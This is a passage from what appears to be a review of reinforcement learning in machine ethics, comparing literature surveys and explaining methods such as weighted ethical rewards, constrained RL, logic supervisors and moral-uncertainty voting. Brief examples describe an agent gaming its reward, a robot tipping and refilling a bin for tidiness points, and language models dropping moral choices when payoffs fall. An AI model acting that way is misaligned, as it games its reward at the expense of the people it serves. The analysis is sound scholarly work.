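| Paper | Approach | Ethical theory | Technology | Evaluation |
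|---|---|---|---|---|
| Armstrong | Bottom-up | Consequentialist | Bayes' rule and optimisation | Logical proof |
| Abel and colleagues | Bottom-up | Consequentialist | RL | Example scenarios |
| Wu and Lin | Bottom-up | Ambiguous | RL | Test against non-experts |

RL makes up 2 of the 50 entries, or 4%. A broader count could include two more, which would raise the share to 8%. One is Armstrong's agent, which learns its values. The other is the Utilibot, a household robot that Christopher Cloos proposed in 2005. The Utilibot uses a Markov decision process, the mathematical model behind most RL, but Tolmeijer and colleagues classify it as probabilistic reasoning. That seems right, because an agent can calculate the best policy from such a model without trial and error.

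The earlier surveys do contain some RL. Yu and colleagues include one RL paper, Nallur discusses another, and Tolmeijer and colleagues include both. Vishwanath and colleagues claim that these reviews tend to leave out RL agents, which is easier to defend than the claim that they contain no RL. Tolmeijer and colleagues summarise every paper in their appendix and give the two RL papers five sentences in total.

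The survey is also inconsistent about Wu and Lin. In the limitations section, Tolmeijer and colleagues say that they covered only theories programmed directly into the machine. As an example of what they excluded, they give ethics that emerges from human data and cite Wu and Lin, whose paper appears in all three of their classification tables. This may simply be a wrong reference number. But the stated limit also conflicts with their own criterion, which covers systems that become sensitive to ethics through data. A reader who took the limitations section literally would conclude that the survey excluded most RL.

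The table classes Wu and Lin's evaluation as a test against non-experts, which is too generous. Such a test compares a system's behaviour with what ordinary people consider right, but no human supplied their data. The label "ambiguous" for their ethical theory is fairer, because no standard moral theory defines right action as what most people do.

The survey by Tolmeijer and colleagues omits at least two RL papers from 2018. Like Yu and colleagues' survey, it lists the voting system by Noothigattu and colleagues, but it leaves out the Pac-Man paper. It also leaves out a paper by Berberich and Diepold that Zhong and colleagues later classified as RL. Tolmeijer and colleagues call their selection exhaustive but acknowledge that they may have missed a few important papers.

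They noticed that the learning papers stood somewhat apart. They describe machine ethics as a field of separate clusters whose members confirm each other's assumptions and rarely talk to outsiders. One cluster works on norms in groups of agents and another translates ethical theories into logic. Their two examples of what they call the modern learning approach are the papers by Abel and colleagues and by Wu and Lin. This cluster is very small, and its two papers have little in common apart from RL.

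Tolmeijer and colleagues also looked for combinations of theory and technology that nobody had tried. One was a deontological system that relies only on learning, for example by learning which inputs lead to behaviour that follows a set of rules. The 2022 Pac-Man experiments with norms come close to this, though they give the agent its norms in a formal logic.

### Reinforcement learning in a 2025 taxonomy

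By 2025, RL had its own category. Zhong and colleagues organise their survey around three questions about a machine: where its ethical guidance comes from (*source*), how it reaches a decision (*decision*), and how researchers judge the result (*evaluation*). For the pill robot, the source might be a rule from the nurses about refusals, the decision method a logic program, and the evaluation a proof that the program always follows the rule.

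RL belongs under decision, as one of three bottom-up methods. The others are case-based reasoning and supervised learning, in which a system learns from labelled examples. Zhong and colleagues list six RL papers. Three of them, by Abel and colleagues, Wu and Lin, and Berberich and Diepold, date from 2018 or earlier. The newer three show how varied the sources of guidance can be:

- In a system by Krening (2023), a person lists the possible actions and their consequences and decides how good or bad each consequence is. Q-learning then works out which sequence of actions has the highest utility, much as a utilitarian would.
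- Vishwanath, Bøhn and others (2023) combine RL with a neural network to build a virtuous agent that faces moral dilemmas in role-playing games.
- Roselló-Marín and colleagues (2022) built a chatbot that asks people survey questions while they play a game. It learns to be respectful because it receives a punishment for interrupting a player who is absorbed in the game.

The survey lists the chatbot both as an RL system and among systems guided by general rules, the latter because its designers chose the value of respect in advance. Classifying the source of a system's ethics separately from how it makes decisions is useful because a single label such as "bottom-up" hides the fact that a person often supplies the ethics in RL.

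The bottom-up label fits RL poorly for another reason. Zhong and colleagues describe bottom-up methods as learning and imitating ethical behaviour from human examples. Wu and Lin's method is at least intended to do this, but Krening's system needs no examples of ethical behaviour, only the values that a person has assigned to the consequences.

Their survey also reports a rise in virtue ethics and lists seven works based on it, including the role-playing agent. Here RL helped fill a gap that Tolmeijer and colleagues had found. Zhong and colleagues see lifelong learning as one attraction of virtue ethics for such systems, since virtuous people try to do better the next time they face a similar situation.

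RL makes up about 12% of the 52 entries in the table of decision methods, compared with 4% in the survey by Tolmeijer and colleagues. The comparison is rough because Zhong and colleagues wanted a representative overview and did not try to find every paper. They also concentrate on single agents and mention only a few studies in which several agents learn together. Logic-based systems still account for 25 of the 52 entries.

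## Why did those surveys contain so little reinforcement learning?

Tolmeijer and colleagues classified only two of their 50 entries as reinforcement learning (RL). The publication dates suggest that few RL papers on machine ethics existed by then, though the surveyors probably missed several of them. The survey gives a fair picture of the field if there were few papers to find, but it makes early machine ethics look more devoted to logic than it was if the surveyors missed many.

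### The later reviewers' explanation

Vishwanath and colleagues think the reason is timing. They write that studies of machine ethics in RL became more common only "in the last years", which would explain why there were few papers to find. They don't ask whether the earlier surveyors' search words or selection rules excluded any papers, although they borrowed much of their own search method from Tolmeijer and colleagues.

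They searched seven databases for articles that contained the phrase "reinforcement learning" and at least one of eight names for the field or its subject. Tolmeijer and colleagues had used seven of these names, and the eighth was "value alignment". The search returned 605 results: 172 from Wiley Online Library, 158 from the ACM Digital Library, 146 from SpringerLink, 51 from IEEE Xplore, 41 from Scopus, 21 from ScienceDirect and 16 from Web of Science.

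The three largest sources are publishers' libraries, which usually search an article's whole text, including its references. Scopus and Web of Science normally search only titles, abstracts and keywords. An article on warehouse robots that cites the book *Machine Ethics* once could therefore turn up in a SpringerLink search but not in a Scopus search. This may be why the team discarded about nine results in ten. They kept journal articles, conference papers and book chapters that dealt with both RL and machine ethics and were published before 4 January 2024.

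It isn't clear how many papers the review kept. Its 2024 version gives the number as 62 in the introduction but 48 in the caption to the diagram of the selection process. Excluding one reference that looks like a mistake, the tables that classify the papers contain 49, which is closer to the smaller number.

### Papers by year

Vishwanath and colleagues show their yearly numbers in a bar chart, and describe a consistent rise since 2020 with a peak in 2023. Sorting the 49 papers in their tables by the year printed in the bibliography gives a bumpier picture:

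| Year | Papers |
|---|---|
| 2015 | 1 |
| 2016 | 0 |
| 2017 | 1 |
| 2018 | 8 |
| 2019 | 5 |
| 2020 | 3 |
| 2021 | 10 |
| 2022 | 11 |
| 2023 | 9 |
| 2024 (three days) | 1 |

This count peaks in 2022. If the team really kept 62 papers, the 13 missing from the tables could move the peak to 2023, so the disagreement may not mean much.

Timing is a fairly good explanation. Of the 49 papers, 31 appeared in 2021 or later, after all the earlier surveys were in print. Yu and colleagues published their survey in 2018, so they could hardly have covered much of that year's work. Tolmeijer and colleagues list no system newer than 2018, so they had probably finished most of their searching well before their survey came out.

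But the table also contains ten papers from 2018 or earlier and five from 2019. The low figure for 2020 makes the later growth look steeper than it was. The yearly number tripled from 2020 to 2023, but it had already been eight in 2018 and reached only nine in 2023.

### Two searches compared

The surveyors' methods could explain why some of those ten early papers are missing. The two systematic searches differ in several ways:

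| | Search published in 2020 | Search published in 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Required term | "implementation" | "reinforcement learning" |
| Names for the field | Seven | The same seven, plus "value alignment" |
| Databases | Eight | Seven of the same eight, without AAAI Publications |
| Results | 706 | 605 |
| Team followed up references | Yes | Not mentioned |
| Papers that only argue a position | Excluded unless detailed enough to build from | Included |

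The most obvious possible cause is that the search terms left out "value alignment". Someone who trains an RL agent to respect human preferences may well use that phrase and never write "machine ethics". Tolmeijer and colleagues may have thought it too theoretical, as they did "friendly AI". It is hard to say how many papers they missed as a result, because Vishwanath and colleagues report one total for all eight names. Repeating the 2024 search without "value alignment" would provide an answer.

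The search term "implementation" may also have excluded a few papers. People who build a logic-based system tend to say they implemented it, whereas people who work on RL tend to say they trained an agent and ran experiments. This probably matters little in a full-text search, since a long paper is likely to use the word somewhere, but it could matter in Scopus, where an abstract has only a few sentences in which to use it.

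The selection rules had a more definite effect. Vishwanath and colleagues sort 42 of the papers in their review by type of contribution, and 12 of these are labelled only "argumentative/theoretical". Most of the 12 would probably not have met the earlier survey's selection rules. The labels are rough, but they suggest that the two reviews differ partly because the later one had broader rules for inclusion.

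The newer search also has gaps. Its bibliography lists neither Berberich and Diepold's RL paper nor Abel and colleagues' Burning Room paper, although the latter has "Reinforcement Learning" in its title. Vishwanath and colleagues cite Armstrong as an example of early work on the topic, but Armstrong's agent learns its values without RL.

Vishwanath and colleagues searched for RL by name for their 2024 review, but they missed the paper by Abel and colleagues, one of the best-known examples. This is probably partly because that paper was presented at an AAAI workshop, and AAAI Publications is the one database the team dropped. That can't be the whole reason, because the review includes a 2017 AAAI workshop paper, which the team found through Scopus, as its link shows. Vishwanath and colleagues admit that no systematic review of this field is likely to be exhaustive, so a missing RL paper is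 weak evidence of anything special about the surveys before 2020.

### Ten early papers against the 2020 criteria

One way to separate these causes is to ask whether Tolmeijer and colleagues would have accepted early RL papers from the 2024 review. Neither team has done this, so the reconstruction below considers the first ten of the 15 pre-2020 papers in the review's tables, ordered alphabetically by first author. The judgements are based on each paper's title, date and place of publication, and on how Vishwanath and colleagues classify it. Reading all ten papers in full might change a few of them.

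Two groups wrote seven of the ten papers. Daniel Kasenberg, Thomas Arnold and Matthias Scheutz wrote three between them, mostly about norms. Avinash Balakrishnan, Djallel Bouneffouf, Nicholas Mattei and Francesca Rossi wrote three on keeping online systems within set limits, for example by not recommending certain films to children. Bouneffouf, Mattei and Rossi also worked on the Pac-Man paper with Noothigattu. Of the other three, John Bragg and Ibrahim Habli wrote one on safety, Shani Alkoby and colleagues wrote one on teaching agents social behaviour, and Chen and colleagues wrote one on empathetic learning.

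The first possible explanation is the choice of search words. None of the ten titles contains any of the seven names that Tolmeijer and colleagues searched for, and only one contains "value alignment". A database would have had to find a matching phrase in the abstract, text or references. This was quite possible in the full-text libraries, so the titles alone don't rule out a match.

The table shows whether each paper meets three further criteria: it appeared by 2018, the year of the newest systems in the survey; it presents a working system or a detailed design; and ethics is its main subject. All ten have an acceptable form, since each is a conference paper, workshop paper or journal article.

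| Paper | Date | System or design | Mainly about ethics | Likely verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arnold and colleagues (2017), value alignment and accountability | Pass | Doubtful | Pass | Doubtful |
| Balakrishnan and colleagues (2018), film recommendations | Pass | Pass | Doubtful | Doubtful |
| Bragg and Habli (2018), acceptable safety | Pass | Fail | Fail | Out |
| Kasenberg and Scheutz (2018), conflicts between norms | Pass | Pass | Pass | In |
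| Kasenberg and colleagues (2018), norms and rewards | Pass | Pass | Pass | In |
| Alkoby and colleagues (2019), social behaviour | Fail | Doubtful | Doubtful | Out |
| Balakrishnan and colleagues (2019), ethical priorities | Fail | Pass | Pass | Out |
| Balakrishnan and colleagues (2019), behavioural constraints | Fail | Pass | Doubtful | Out |
| Chen and colleagues (2019), empathetic learning | Fail | Pass | Pass | Out |
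| Noothigattu and colleagues (2019), Pac-Man | Fail | Pass | Pass | Out |

Publication date alone excludes five of the ten papers, three of which would otherwise have qualified. Bragg and Habli's paper is about when an RL system is safe enough. Vishwanath and colleagues label it only as argumentative, so it would have been excluded even if the search had found it.

That leaves two papers that Tolmeijer and colleagues probably should have included, and two more that they might have. The first two appeared at the 2018 AAAI/ACM Conference on AI, Ethics, and Society, whose proceedings are in the ACM Digital Library, which Tolmeijer and colleagues searched. The published record doesn't show whether the search terms failed to match these papers or someone saw them and rejected them.

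Adding the two clear cases to the survey would raise RL from 2 of 50 entries to 4 of 52, or about 8%. Adding the doubtful ones as well would make it 6 of 54, or 11%. Even if the team had accepted all ten papers from 2018 or earlier in the later review's tables, including the five that this reconstruction didn't test, RL would have made up no more than 12 of 60 entries. A better search would therefore have represented RL more accurately, but logic would still have dominated the survey.

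### Preprints and new titles

The reconstruction also suggests why the Pac-Man paper is missing. In 2018 it was a preprint, a paper released before a journal or conference has accepted it, and Tolmeijer and colleagues excluded unpublished work. The *IBM Journal of Research and Development* printed it in 2019, which made the published version newer than anything in their survey. Berberich and Diepold also released their paper as a preprint in 2018, so the same rule would have excluded it. The rule is documented, and it is a fairly safe inference that it caused both omissions.

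Noothigattu and colleagues also did not add ethics to the title of their Pac-Man paper until 2019. Balakrishnan and colleagues similarly wrote about "behavioral constraints" on film recommendations in their 2018 conference paper, then about "ethical priorities" in their 2019 article in the same IBM journal.

So some of the apparent growth may come from researchers using a new name for work they were already doing. A surveyor who skimmed titles in 2018 would have had little reason to open either of the earlier papers. Two examples from overlapping teams do not establish a trend, but the literature is so small that these teams wrote much of it.

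### Why so few papers existed

Surveys from before 2020 could not include papers from 2022, but that doesn't explain why people waited so long to write those papers. Christopher Watkins introduced Q-learning in 1989, 17 years before the Andersons and Armen published MedEthEx.

Vishwanath and colleagues connect the recent interest in RL with the success of deep RL at computer games, and cite the 2015 *Nature* article describing a DeepMind program that learned to play Atari games at a human level. Ethics papers using RL started appearing in numbers around 2018, as one would expect if researchers needed a year or two to learn the technique and another year to get a paper accepted.

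The rise of deep RL fits the dates, but much of the early work didn't need it. Wu and Lin used a relative of Q-learning in a room of 100 squares, and Abel and colleagues worked with problems small enough to solve by direct calculation. A researcher in 1995 could have built the robot on six squares and its jigsaw penalty. At first, deep RL probably brought machine ethics attention rather than necessary methods. It made learning agents look as if they might soon act in the world and would therefore need ethics.

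Researchers in machine ethics also had reasons to avoid learning, because it poses real difficulties. None of the surveys gives these difficulties as the cause of the gap, so their effect is an inference.

The most practical reason is the shortage of data. A pill robot that visits one resident each morning can collect at most 365 refusals in a year, and some of what it tried would have upset her. RL agents often need many thousands of attempts, so the robot would have to practise in a simulator. Somebody would have to program how upset the simulated resident gets, and so decide much of the ethics before the learning began. Wu and Lin used synthetic data instead of real data, as did the Pac-Man team.

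There is also no agreed score for ethical behaviour. A chess game ends with a clear result, whereas two good nurses may disagree about whether the robot should have asked again. The Andersons dealt with this by using only cases on which experts agree. But an RL agent has to receive a number after every action, including the ones people argue about.

The difficulty of verification probably also put researchers off reinforcement learning. The proofs that Bringsjord and colleagues wanted and the model checking that Dennis and colleagues used are both hard to apply to a large neural network. Choosing a method whose results nobody could check would have seemed unreasonable to someone whose main worry was a robot harming a patient.

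At least some opinion later moved towards RL. In his doctoral dissertation, Kaas (2022) argues that bottom-up RL methods are the best suited to implementing machine ethics, an approach he calls "raising ethical machines". One dissertation doesn't show how many people held this view.

### Did the papers go somewhere else?

RL papers on ethics often appeared alongside work on AI safety, outside the journals that philosophers read. For example, Abel and colleagues' paper appears next to *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* in the list of papers from AAAI's *AI, Ethics, and Society* workshop, which also includes *Taxonomy of Pathways to Dangerous Artificial Intelligence*. None of the ten papers in the reconstruction appeared in a philosophy or ethics journal. Later papers did, including Haas's *Moral Gridworlds* (2020) in *Minds and Machines* and a 2022 article by Neufeld and colleagues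 in *Ethics and Information Technology*.

The separation was also visible from the other side. *Reading the ethicists 2*, a post on the Alignment Forum, describes a skim of the titles and some abstracts from five years of these and similar journals, looking for work on aligning AI. It found about ten papers per journal with even a remote chance of being relevant. This is one reader's impression, but the need for such a search shows that the reader was not part of that literature.

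Separate venues are a weaker explanation than they first appear, because databases cover many venues at once. Yu and colleagues also drew on the leading AI conferences, where RL researchers like to publish, and listed only one RL paper. If there had been many more, they were in a good position to see them.

### Growth compared with what?

The tables in the 2024 review contain 16 papers from 2018 to 2020 and 30 from 2021 to 2023, an increase of nearly 90%. This may reflect a growing interest in ethics, or just the growth of RL research as a whole. Vishwanath and colleagues count only the papers on ethics, so their figures do not show whether ethics made up a larger share of RL research in the later period.

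For the surveys, RL's share of machine ethics matters more than machine ethics' share of RL research, and timing alone does not explain well why they included so little RL. If surveyors had left RL out only because it was too new, a survey written after the growth should include many RL papers. The 2025 survey by Zhong and colleagues was not meant to be exhaustive, but it lists only three RL papers from after 2018, out of at least 30 available.

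## How does reinforcement learning define ethical behaviour?

An RL agent has states, actions, a reward function and a rule for learning. None of these is an obvious place for a moral theory, so researchers have to translate the ethics into one of them or add a new part. Vishwanath and colleagues sorted the papers in their 2024 review by the part that the researchers changed, by the kind of RL and by ethical theory. Their tables contain these numbers:

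| Sorted by | Number of papers |
|---|---|
| Part changed | Reward function 22, policy 8, value function 3, objective function 2, other 4 |
| Kind of RL | Regular 14, multi-objective 13, inverse 7, constrained or safe 3, partially observable 2, other 5 |
| Ethical theory | Human expert values 13, deontology 12, consequentialism 11, virtue ethics 4, unspecified 5 |

A few papers appear in two groups, and some in none. "Regular" RL means standard methods such as Q-learning, while multi-objective RL gives the agent several separate rewards.

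The summary sentences in Vishwanath and colleagues' review do not always match its tables. They write that most researchers adopted multi-objective or inverse RL, but only 19 of the 42 papers in the table of RL types are in those two groups, and regular RL is the largest group. They are right that most researchers changed the reward function or the policy, since this was the case in 27 of the 35 papers in the first table.

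The numbers for ethical theory should be treated with more caution. Most of the papers don't state an ethical theory, so the reviewers assigned one themselves, leaving only five papers as unspecified. They classed a paper as deontological if it turned norms into code, even if the agent then maximised a score. If a paper mentioned no rules or norms, they defaulted to consequentialism, so some of the 11 consequentialist papers may be by people who never considered which theory to use. The reviewers also split five closely related papers by one team, putting two under consequentialism and three under deontology. One of the four papers they listed under virtue ethics is about explaining the predictions of classifiers. They probably meant to cite the entry before it in their bibliography, *Machine Ethics and the Architecture of Virtue*.

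### Ethics as a second reward

*Instilling moral value alignment by means of multi-objective reinforcement learning* (Rodriguez-Soto, Serramia and colleagues, 2022) gives the most exact definition. It defines a moral value, such as civility, as a set of norms that forbid, permit or oblige certain actions, together with a function that rates actions from −1 (very blameworthy) to 1 (very praiseworthy). The ratings are needed because some actions are good without being obligatory, such as sitting with a lonely care-home resident after handing out the pills. Philosophers call such actions supererogatory.

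Both parts become rewards. The agent loses 1 each time it violates a norm, and it gains the rating of any praiseworthy action it performs. Blameworthy actions that no norm forbids score 0. The agent also has an ordinary reward for its task. Let *V*₀, *V*ₙ and *V*ₑ be the totals that a policy can expect from the task, the norms and the praiseworthy actions. A policy π is *ethical* if

*V*ₙ(π) = 0, and *V*ₑ(π) is the highest that any policy can reach.

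A policy is *ethical-optimal* if it is ethical and no other ethical policy has a higher *V*₀. This means the agent must never break a norm, must do as much good as possible, and, within those two requirements, should do its job as well as it can.

Standard RL methods need a single number to maximise, so Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues add the rewards together:

task reward + *w* × ethical reward.

The problem is to find a weight *w* for the ethics score that gives the ethical-optimal policy the highest total. Suppose the pill robot has two policies. With policy A, it hurries through its round and scores 10 on the task and 0 on ethics. With policy B, it waits for residents to answer and scores 7 on the task and 2 on ethics. The totals are 10 for A and 7 + 2*w* for B, so B has the higher total when *w* is greater than 1.5.

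Real problems have far more policies, but the method needs to compare only two of them:

1. Compute the *convex hull*, the set of policies that win for at least one positive weight.
2. Take the two policies in this set with the highest ethical scores.
3. Find the weight at which they tie, and choose a slightly larger one.

Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues tried this on their Public Civility Game. An agent on its way to work finds rubbish in its path. It can throw the rubbish aside, which may hit another pedestrian, or carry it to a bin, which takes longer. Hitting the pedestrian scores −1 on ethics, using the bin scores 1, and later rewards count for less.

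| Policy | Task | Ethics | Wins when *w* is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unethical | 4.67 | −0.5 | below 5.2 |
| Regimented (never hits anyone) | 1.43 | 0.12 | between 5.2 and 7 |
| Ethical (always uses the bin) | 0.59 | 0.24 | above 7 |

With the weight set to 7.1, an agent using Q-learning settled on the ethical policy in fewer than 1,500 episodes. The paper prints the weight as 0.71 at one point, but an agent trained with that value would throw rubbish at people.

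The regimented agent isn't ethical by this definition, even though it obeys the only norm. Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues introduced ratings to account for actions that are good but not obligatory, yet their ethical policy has to include as many of these actions as possible. They concede that the definition may seem too restrictive, but say they need it for their mathematical guarantee.

The guarantee also holds only if an ethical policy exists. If a robot could do more good by telling one lie than by being honest, no policy would satisfy both conditions. Utilitarians and Kantians disagree about such cases. The ratings can also go wrong when an ethical policy does exist. If nobody has written a norm against tipping over bins, a cleaning robot can tip over a full bin and refill it again and again to collect the reward for tidiness, and this counts as ethical behaviour.

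### Ethics as a limit

In constrained RL, the designer sets a limit *d* on the expected number of violations instead of choosing a weight, and the agent maximises its expected task reward within that limit. A common way to train such an agent is to subtract a penalty λ from the reward for each violation and adjust λ during training. λ goes up when the recent average number of violations is above *d* and down when it is below.

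Singh, Ghasemi and Crowley (2026), in *Training and Evaluating Ethical Reinforcement Learning Agents on Per-Episode Distributions*, argue that an agent should have to meet the ethical standard in every episode, because good conduct in one does not undo harm in another. An average can hide how violations are distributed. A robot that breaks a norm once on each of ten days averages one violation a day, and so does a robot that behaves perfectly for nine days and breaks ten norms on the last.

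If *G* stands for an episode's task score and violations, and *u* is a formula that turns them into one number, the two approaches are:

- Average first: *u*(expected *G*).
- Judge each episode: expected *u*(*G*).

These are equal when *u* is a weighted sum. Singh and colleagues therefore use a *u* that subtracts a little for each violation and almost cancels the task score once an episode exceeds its allowance of violations. With an allowance of one and a task score of 20, *u* is about 19 for an episode with one violation and about −2 for an episode with two. The agent also needs a running total of its violations to tell whether it has used up its allowance.

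They tested this in Craftax, a survival game, with separate rules against killing harmless animals, cutting too much wood and attacking distant enemies. On average, their method did no better than the usual ones, but it led to fewer violations in the worst tenth of episodes. With an allowance of one violation and equal average task scores, their agent committed 1.04 violations in those episodes, compared with 1.14 for a constrained agent and 2.20 for an agent with weighted rewards. The gain over the constrained agent is small. The designers also make a moral choice when they set the allowance, because an agent that may commit one violation can kill a cow in every game.

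Weighted sums can also rule out a compromise that people might prefer. Suppose the pill robot has a policy C, which scores 8 on the task and 1 on ethics. A nurse might well think C the best compromise, but it beats A only if *w* is above 2 and beats B only if *w* is below 1, so no weight selects it.

### Logic as a supervisor

Designers can also keep norms out of the reward. In *A Normative Supervisor for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2021), Emery Neufeld and colleagues placed a logic program between a trained agent and its environment. Before each move, the program determines which available actions comply with the norms, and the agent takes the compliant action it scores highest. If no action complies, the supervisor looks for the least serious violation. The norms are written in *defeasible* deontic logic, in which a stronger rule can override a weaker one. People can read the norms,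 and can change them without retraining the agent.

Like Arkin's ethical governor, the supervisor filters actions at the last moment. A pill robot could enter a narrow room where every way out leads past someone who has asked for privacy. The filter can choose the least bad exit, but the robot hasn't learned to avoid the room.

*Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance* uses the supervisor during training. The agent receives a punishment whenever the logic program finds a violation. It learns separate scores for compliance and for its task, then combines them in a weighted sum, as in the method of Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues. The paper also uses their theorem that, if at least one ethical policy exists, there is a weight for which every best policy is ethical-optimal.

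Chisholm's puzzle about the surgeon who doesn't operate is a problem for this approach too. *Deontic Paradoxes in ASP with Weak Constraints* (2023) handles such puzzles with rules that a solution may break for a penalty, and the program searches for the solution with the lowest total penalty. This avoids contradictions, but somebody has to set the penalties.

*What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (2026), a design for agents that follow norms, distinguishes norms, which an agent must always obey, from ethics, which may allow compromise. By that standard, much of the work that uses weighted rewards is about ethics, while the supervisor is about norms.

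Singh and colleagues comment that with filters of this kind, safety depends on the machinery rather than on the agent. This may not matter to a hospital, as long as nobody can switch the filter off by accident.

### Ethics as what people do or prefer

In inverse reinforcement learning, an agent infers a reward function from people's behaviour and counts as ethical if it maximises that function, so nobody has to write the ethical reward.

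Suppose a nurse on the six squares often walks from A to C and always takes the detour through D, E and F. A robot that watches her can infer that the penalty for B is above 2, the value at which the two routes score the same, but not whether it is 3 or 300. It also can't tell whether she was avoiding a jigsaw, a wet floor or a talkative resident, which will matter if the jigsaw is on square E tomorrow.

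Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues object that learning from humans guarantees only that a machine will share people's habits, which may not be ethical. They also cite an argument by Thomas Arnold and colleagues that inverse RL cannot infer that an agent has to follow certain norms. For example, a robot sent to buy something must never steal it, but the behaviour of someone who has never stolen would look the same whether they thought theft was wrong or had simply never needed to steal.

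Some studies in this group are only loosely about ethics. Vishwanath and colleagues mention a robot chef that learns to cook the meals its owner likes, but they see little ethical significance in it. A robot that cooks a dish its owner dislikes has done its job poorly, but it has hardly acted unethically.

Other methods ask people to compare outcomes. A common formula, the Bradley–Terry model, assumes that the probability of a person preferring A to B is

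1 / (1 + e^−(*u*(A) − *u*(B))).

If the two options have equal scores, the probability that a person prefers A is 50%. If A scores 1 point higher, it is about 73%. Training adjusts the scores until they fit people's answers, and the agent then maximises the scores. The MORAL system, by Markus Peschl and colleagues (2022), uses people's answers to set the weights of several rewards.

Language-model companies use a similar method, reinforcement learning from human feedback. In *Metanormative Theory for RL-Based Moral Agents*, the philosopher Aleks Knoks and Marija Slavkovik, a co-author of the 2024 review, discuss two of its problems. The moral behaviour may not carry over to new environments, and the only justification for an agent's decision is that it maximised the reward. They also criticise researchers for rarely asking whether the people who give feedback are suitable teachers.

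### Voting among moral theories

*Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty* (Ecoffet and Lehman, 2020) assumes that nobody knows which moral theory is right. The agent has a *credence* in each theory, which is the probability that the theory is correct. The designer can set these probabilities or take them from a survey.

In one example, a runaway trolley is heading for ten people. The agent can push a large man onto the track, which stops the trolley but harms him. It can also switch the trolley to a track with two people on it, or do nothing. The utilitarian scores count everyone harmed, while the deontological scores count only harm that the agent causes and treat pushing someone as worse than redirecting a trolley.

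The obvious method is to average the scores, weighted by credence. With equal credences, the averages are −2.5 for pushing, −1.5 for switching and −5 for doing nothing, so the agent switches. But the theories' scores have no common unit. If the designer multiplied the utilitarian scores by ten, their ranking of the options would stay the same, but pushing would now average −7 and switching −10.5, so the agent would push the man.

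*Variance voting* removes this dependence on units. It subtracts a theory's average score from each of its scores, then divides by the scores' standard deviation, which measures how spread out they are. The table does this only for the trolley decision, while Ecoffet and Lehman average the spread over all the situations the agent meets.

| Action | Utilitarian | Deontological | Utilitarian, rescaled | Deontological, rescaled | Average |
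|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push the man | −1 | −4 | 0.83 | −1.37 | −0.27 |
| Switch | −2 | −1 | 0.58 | 0.39 | 0.49 |
| Do nothing | −10 | 0 | −1.41 | 0.98 | −0.21 |

Switching wins, although neither theory ranks it first. Multiplying the utilitarian scores by ten no longer changes anything.

The alternative, *Nash voting*, treats each theory as a player with an equal budget of votes, weighted by the theory's credence. If there is only one decision, each player learns to put all its votes on its favourite action. The theory with the higher credence then wins, however many people are on the track, and the agent never switches. When Ecoffet and Lehman gave the agent two simpler trolley problems in a row, the players learned to save votes for the more important one.

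Variance voting also has a flaw, because adding an option that no theory favours can change the agent's choice. Suppose the agent can either do nothing, which harms ten people, or redirect the trolley towards one person. With 60% credence in utilitarianism, it redirects the trolley. Now add a button that would harm 300 people. Neither theory favours pressing it, but it widens the range of utilitarian scores so much that the difference between harming ten people and harming one almost disappears. In the paper's calculation, doing nothing then beats redirecting by 0.73 to 0.68. Ecoffet and Lehman expect every voting method to have some such flaw because of Arrow's theorem, a result about the limits of voting systems.

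### Moral rewards between players

When several agents learn together, the choice that is best for each one may leave them all worse off. Elizaveta Tennant, Stephen Hailes and Mirco Musolesi study this in *Modeling Moral Choices in Social Dilemmas with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2023). Their agents repeatedly play games such as the prisoner's dilemma, and some receive a moral reward instead of the game's points. The table applies three of these rewards to an invented version of the prisoner's dilemma.

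| Agent / partner | Points | Utilitarian reward | Equality reward | Kindness reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperates / cooperates | 3 / 3 | 6 | 1 | 1 |
| Cooperates / cheats | 0 / 5 | 5 | 0 | 1 |
| Cheats / cooperates | 5 / 0 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Cheats / cheats | 1 / 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

The utilitarian reward is the sum of both players' points, so cooperating is always better. The equality reward measures how similar their points are, so it is the same when both cheat as when both cooperate. The kindness reward goes to an agent for cooperating, even with a partner who always cheats. The deontological reward penalises an agent only for cheating a partner who cooperated in the previous round.

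The utilitarian and equality rewards require knowing what the other player received, which is easy in a laboratory game but often impossible elsewhere. *Self-Referenced Social Preferences* (2026) studies cooperation among agents that can't observe each other's rewards.

Tennant and colleagues later used such rewards to train a language model on the prisoner's dilemma. They found that a model trained to be selfish could unlearn selfishness, and that some of the moral strategies carried over to similar games. *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* (2025) describes a method that avoids trial and error. The researchers calculated the best moves for a selfish player and for a "homo moralis", a player from behavioural economics who also considers what would happen if everyone acted the same way. They then trained GPT-4o to copy these moves. *When Ethics and Payoffs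 Diverge* (2025) reports that language models without such training often abandon the moral option when it would lower their payoff.

### Virtue as a learned habit

Virtue ethics is about character, so an RL version needs to model lasting traits as well as score single acts. *Artificial virtuous agents in a multiagent tragedy of the commons* (Jakob Stenseke, 2022) gives its agents dispositions that change with experience. In a tragedy of the commons, each person gains by taking more of a shared resource, but together they use it up. The agents learn to cooperate, guided by a reward that represents *eudaimonia*, Aristotle's word for living well.

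The role-playing agent by Vishwanath, Bøhn and others, described in *Towards Artificial Virtuous Agents* (2022), relies on *affinity-based* RL. The designer decides how often a virtuous agent would take each kind of action, and training penalises the agent for straying from this. In a simple version, the agent maximises

expected reward − λ × (desired share − actual share)².

Suppose the designer wants the pill robot to answer residents truthfully 95% of the time, and sets λ to 20. If the robot is truthful only 45% of the time, it loses 20 × 0.5² = 5 points. Wu and Lin's ethics shaping also pulls an agent towards a pattern of behaviour, but that pattern is supposed to come from people in general rather than from the designer. A fixed share is an odd model of honesty, because a robot could reach 95% with truthful answers about things like the weather and still lie about the pills.

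*Toward Virtuous Reinforcement Learning* (2025) treats virtues as habits that should persist when incentives or partners change. It recommends a separate reward for each goal, so that people can see the trade-offs between the goals.

Knoks and Slavkovik suggest why habits may not be enough. Philosophers distinguish a right action from a *fitting* response, which must also be made for the right reasons. Donating to Doctors Without Borders because most doctors have brown eyes is right but not fitting. Similarly, a robot might be gentle only because residents then take their pills faster. It would look virtuous, but it would stop being gentle if a rougher method were quicker.

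*MoralReason* (2025) used reinforcement learning to train language models to reason according to one moral theory. On unfamiliar dilemmas, the utilitarian model scored 0.964 for agreement with its theory and the deontological model scored 0.657. Virtue ethics was the hardest theory to teach by this method.

### Whose ethics?

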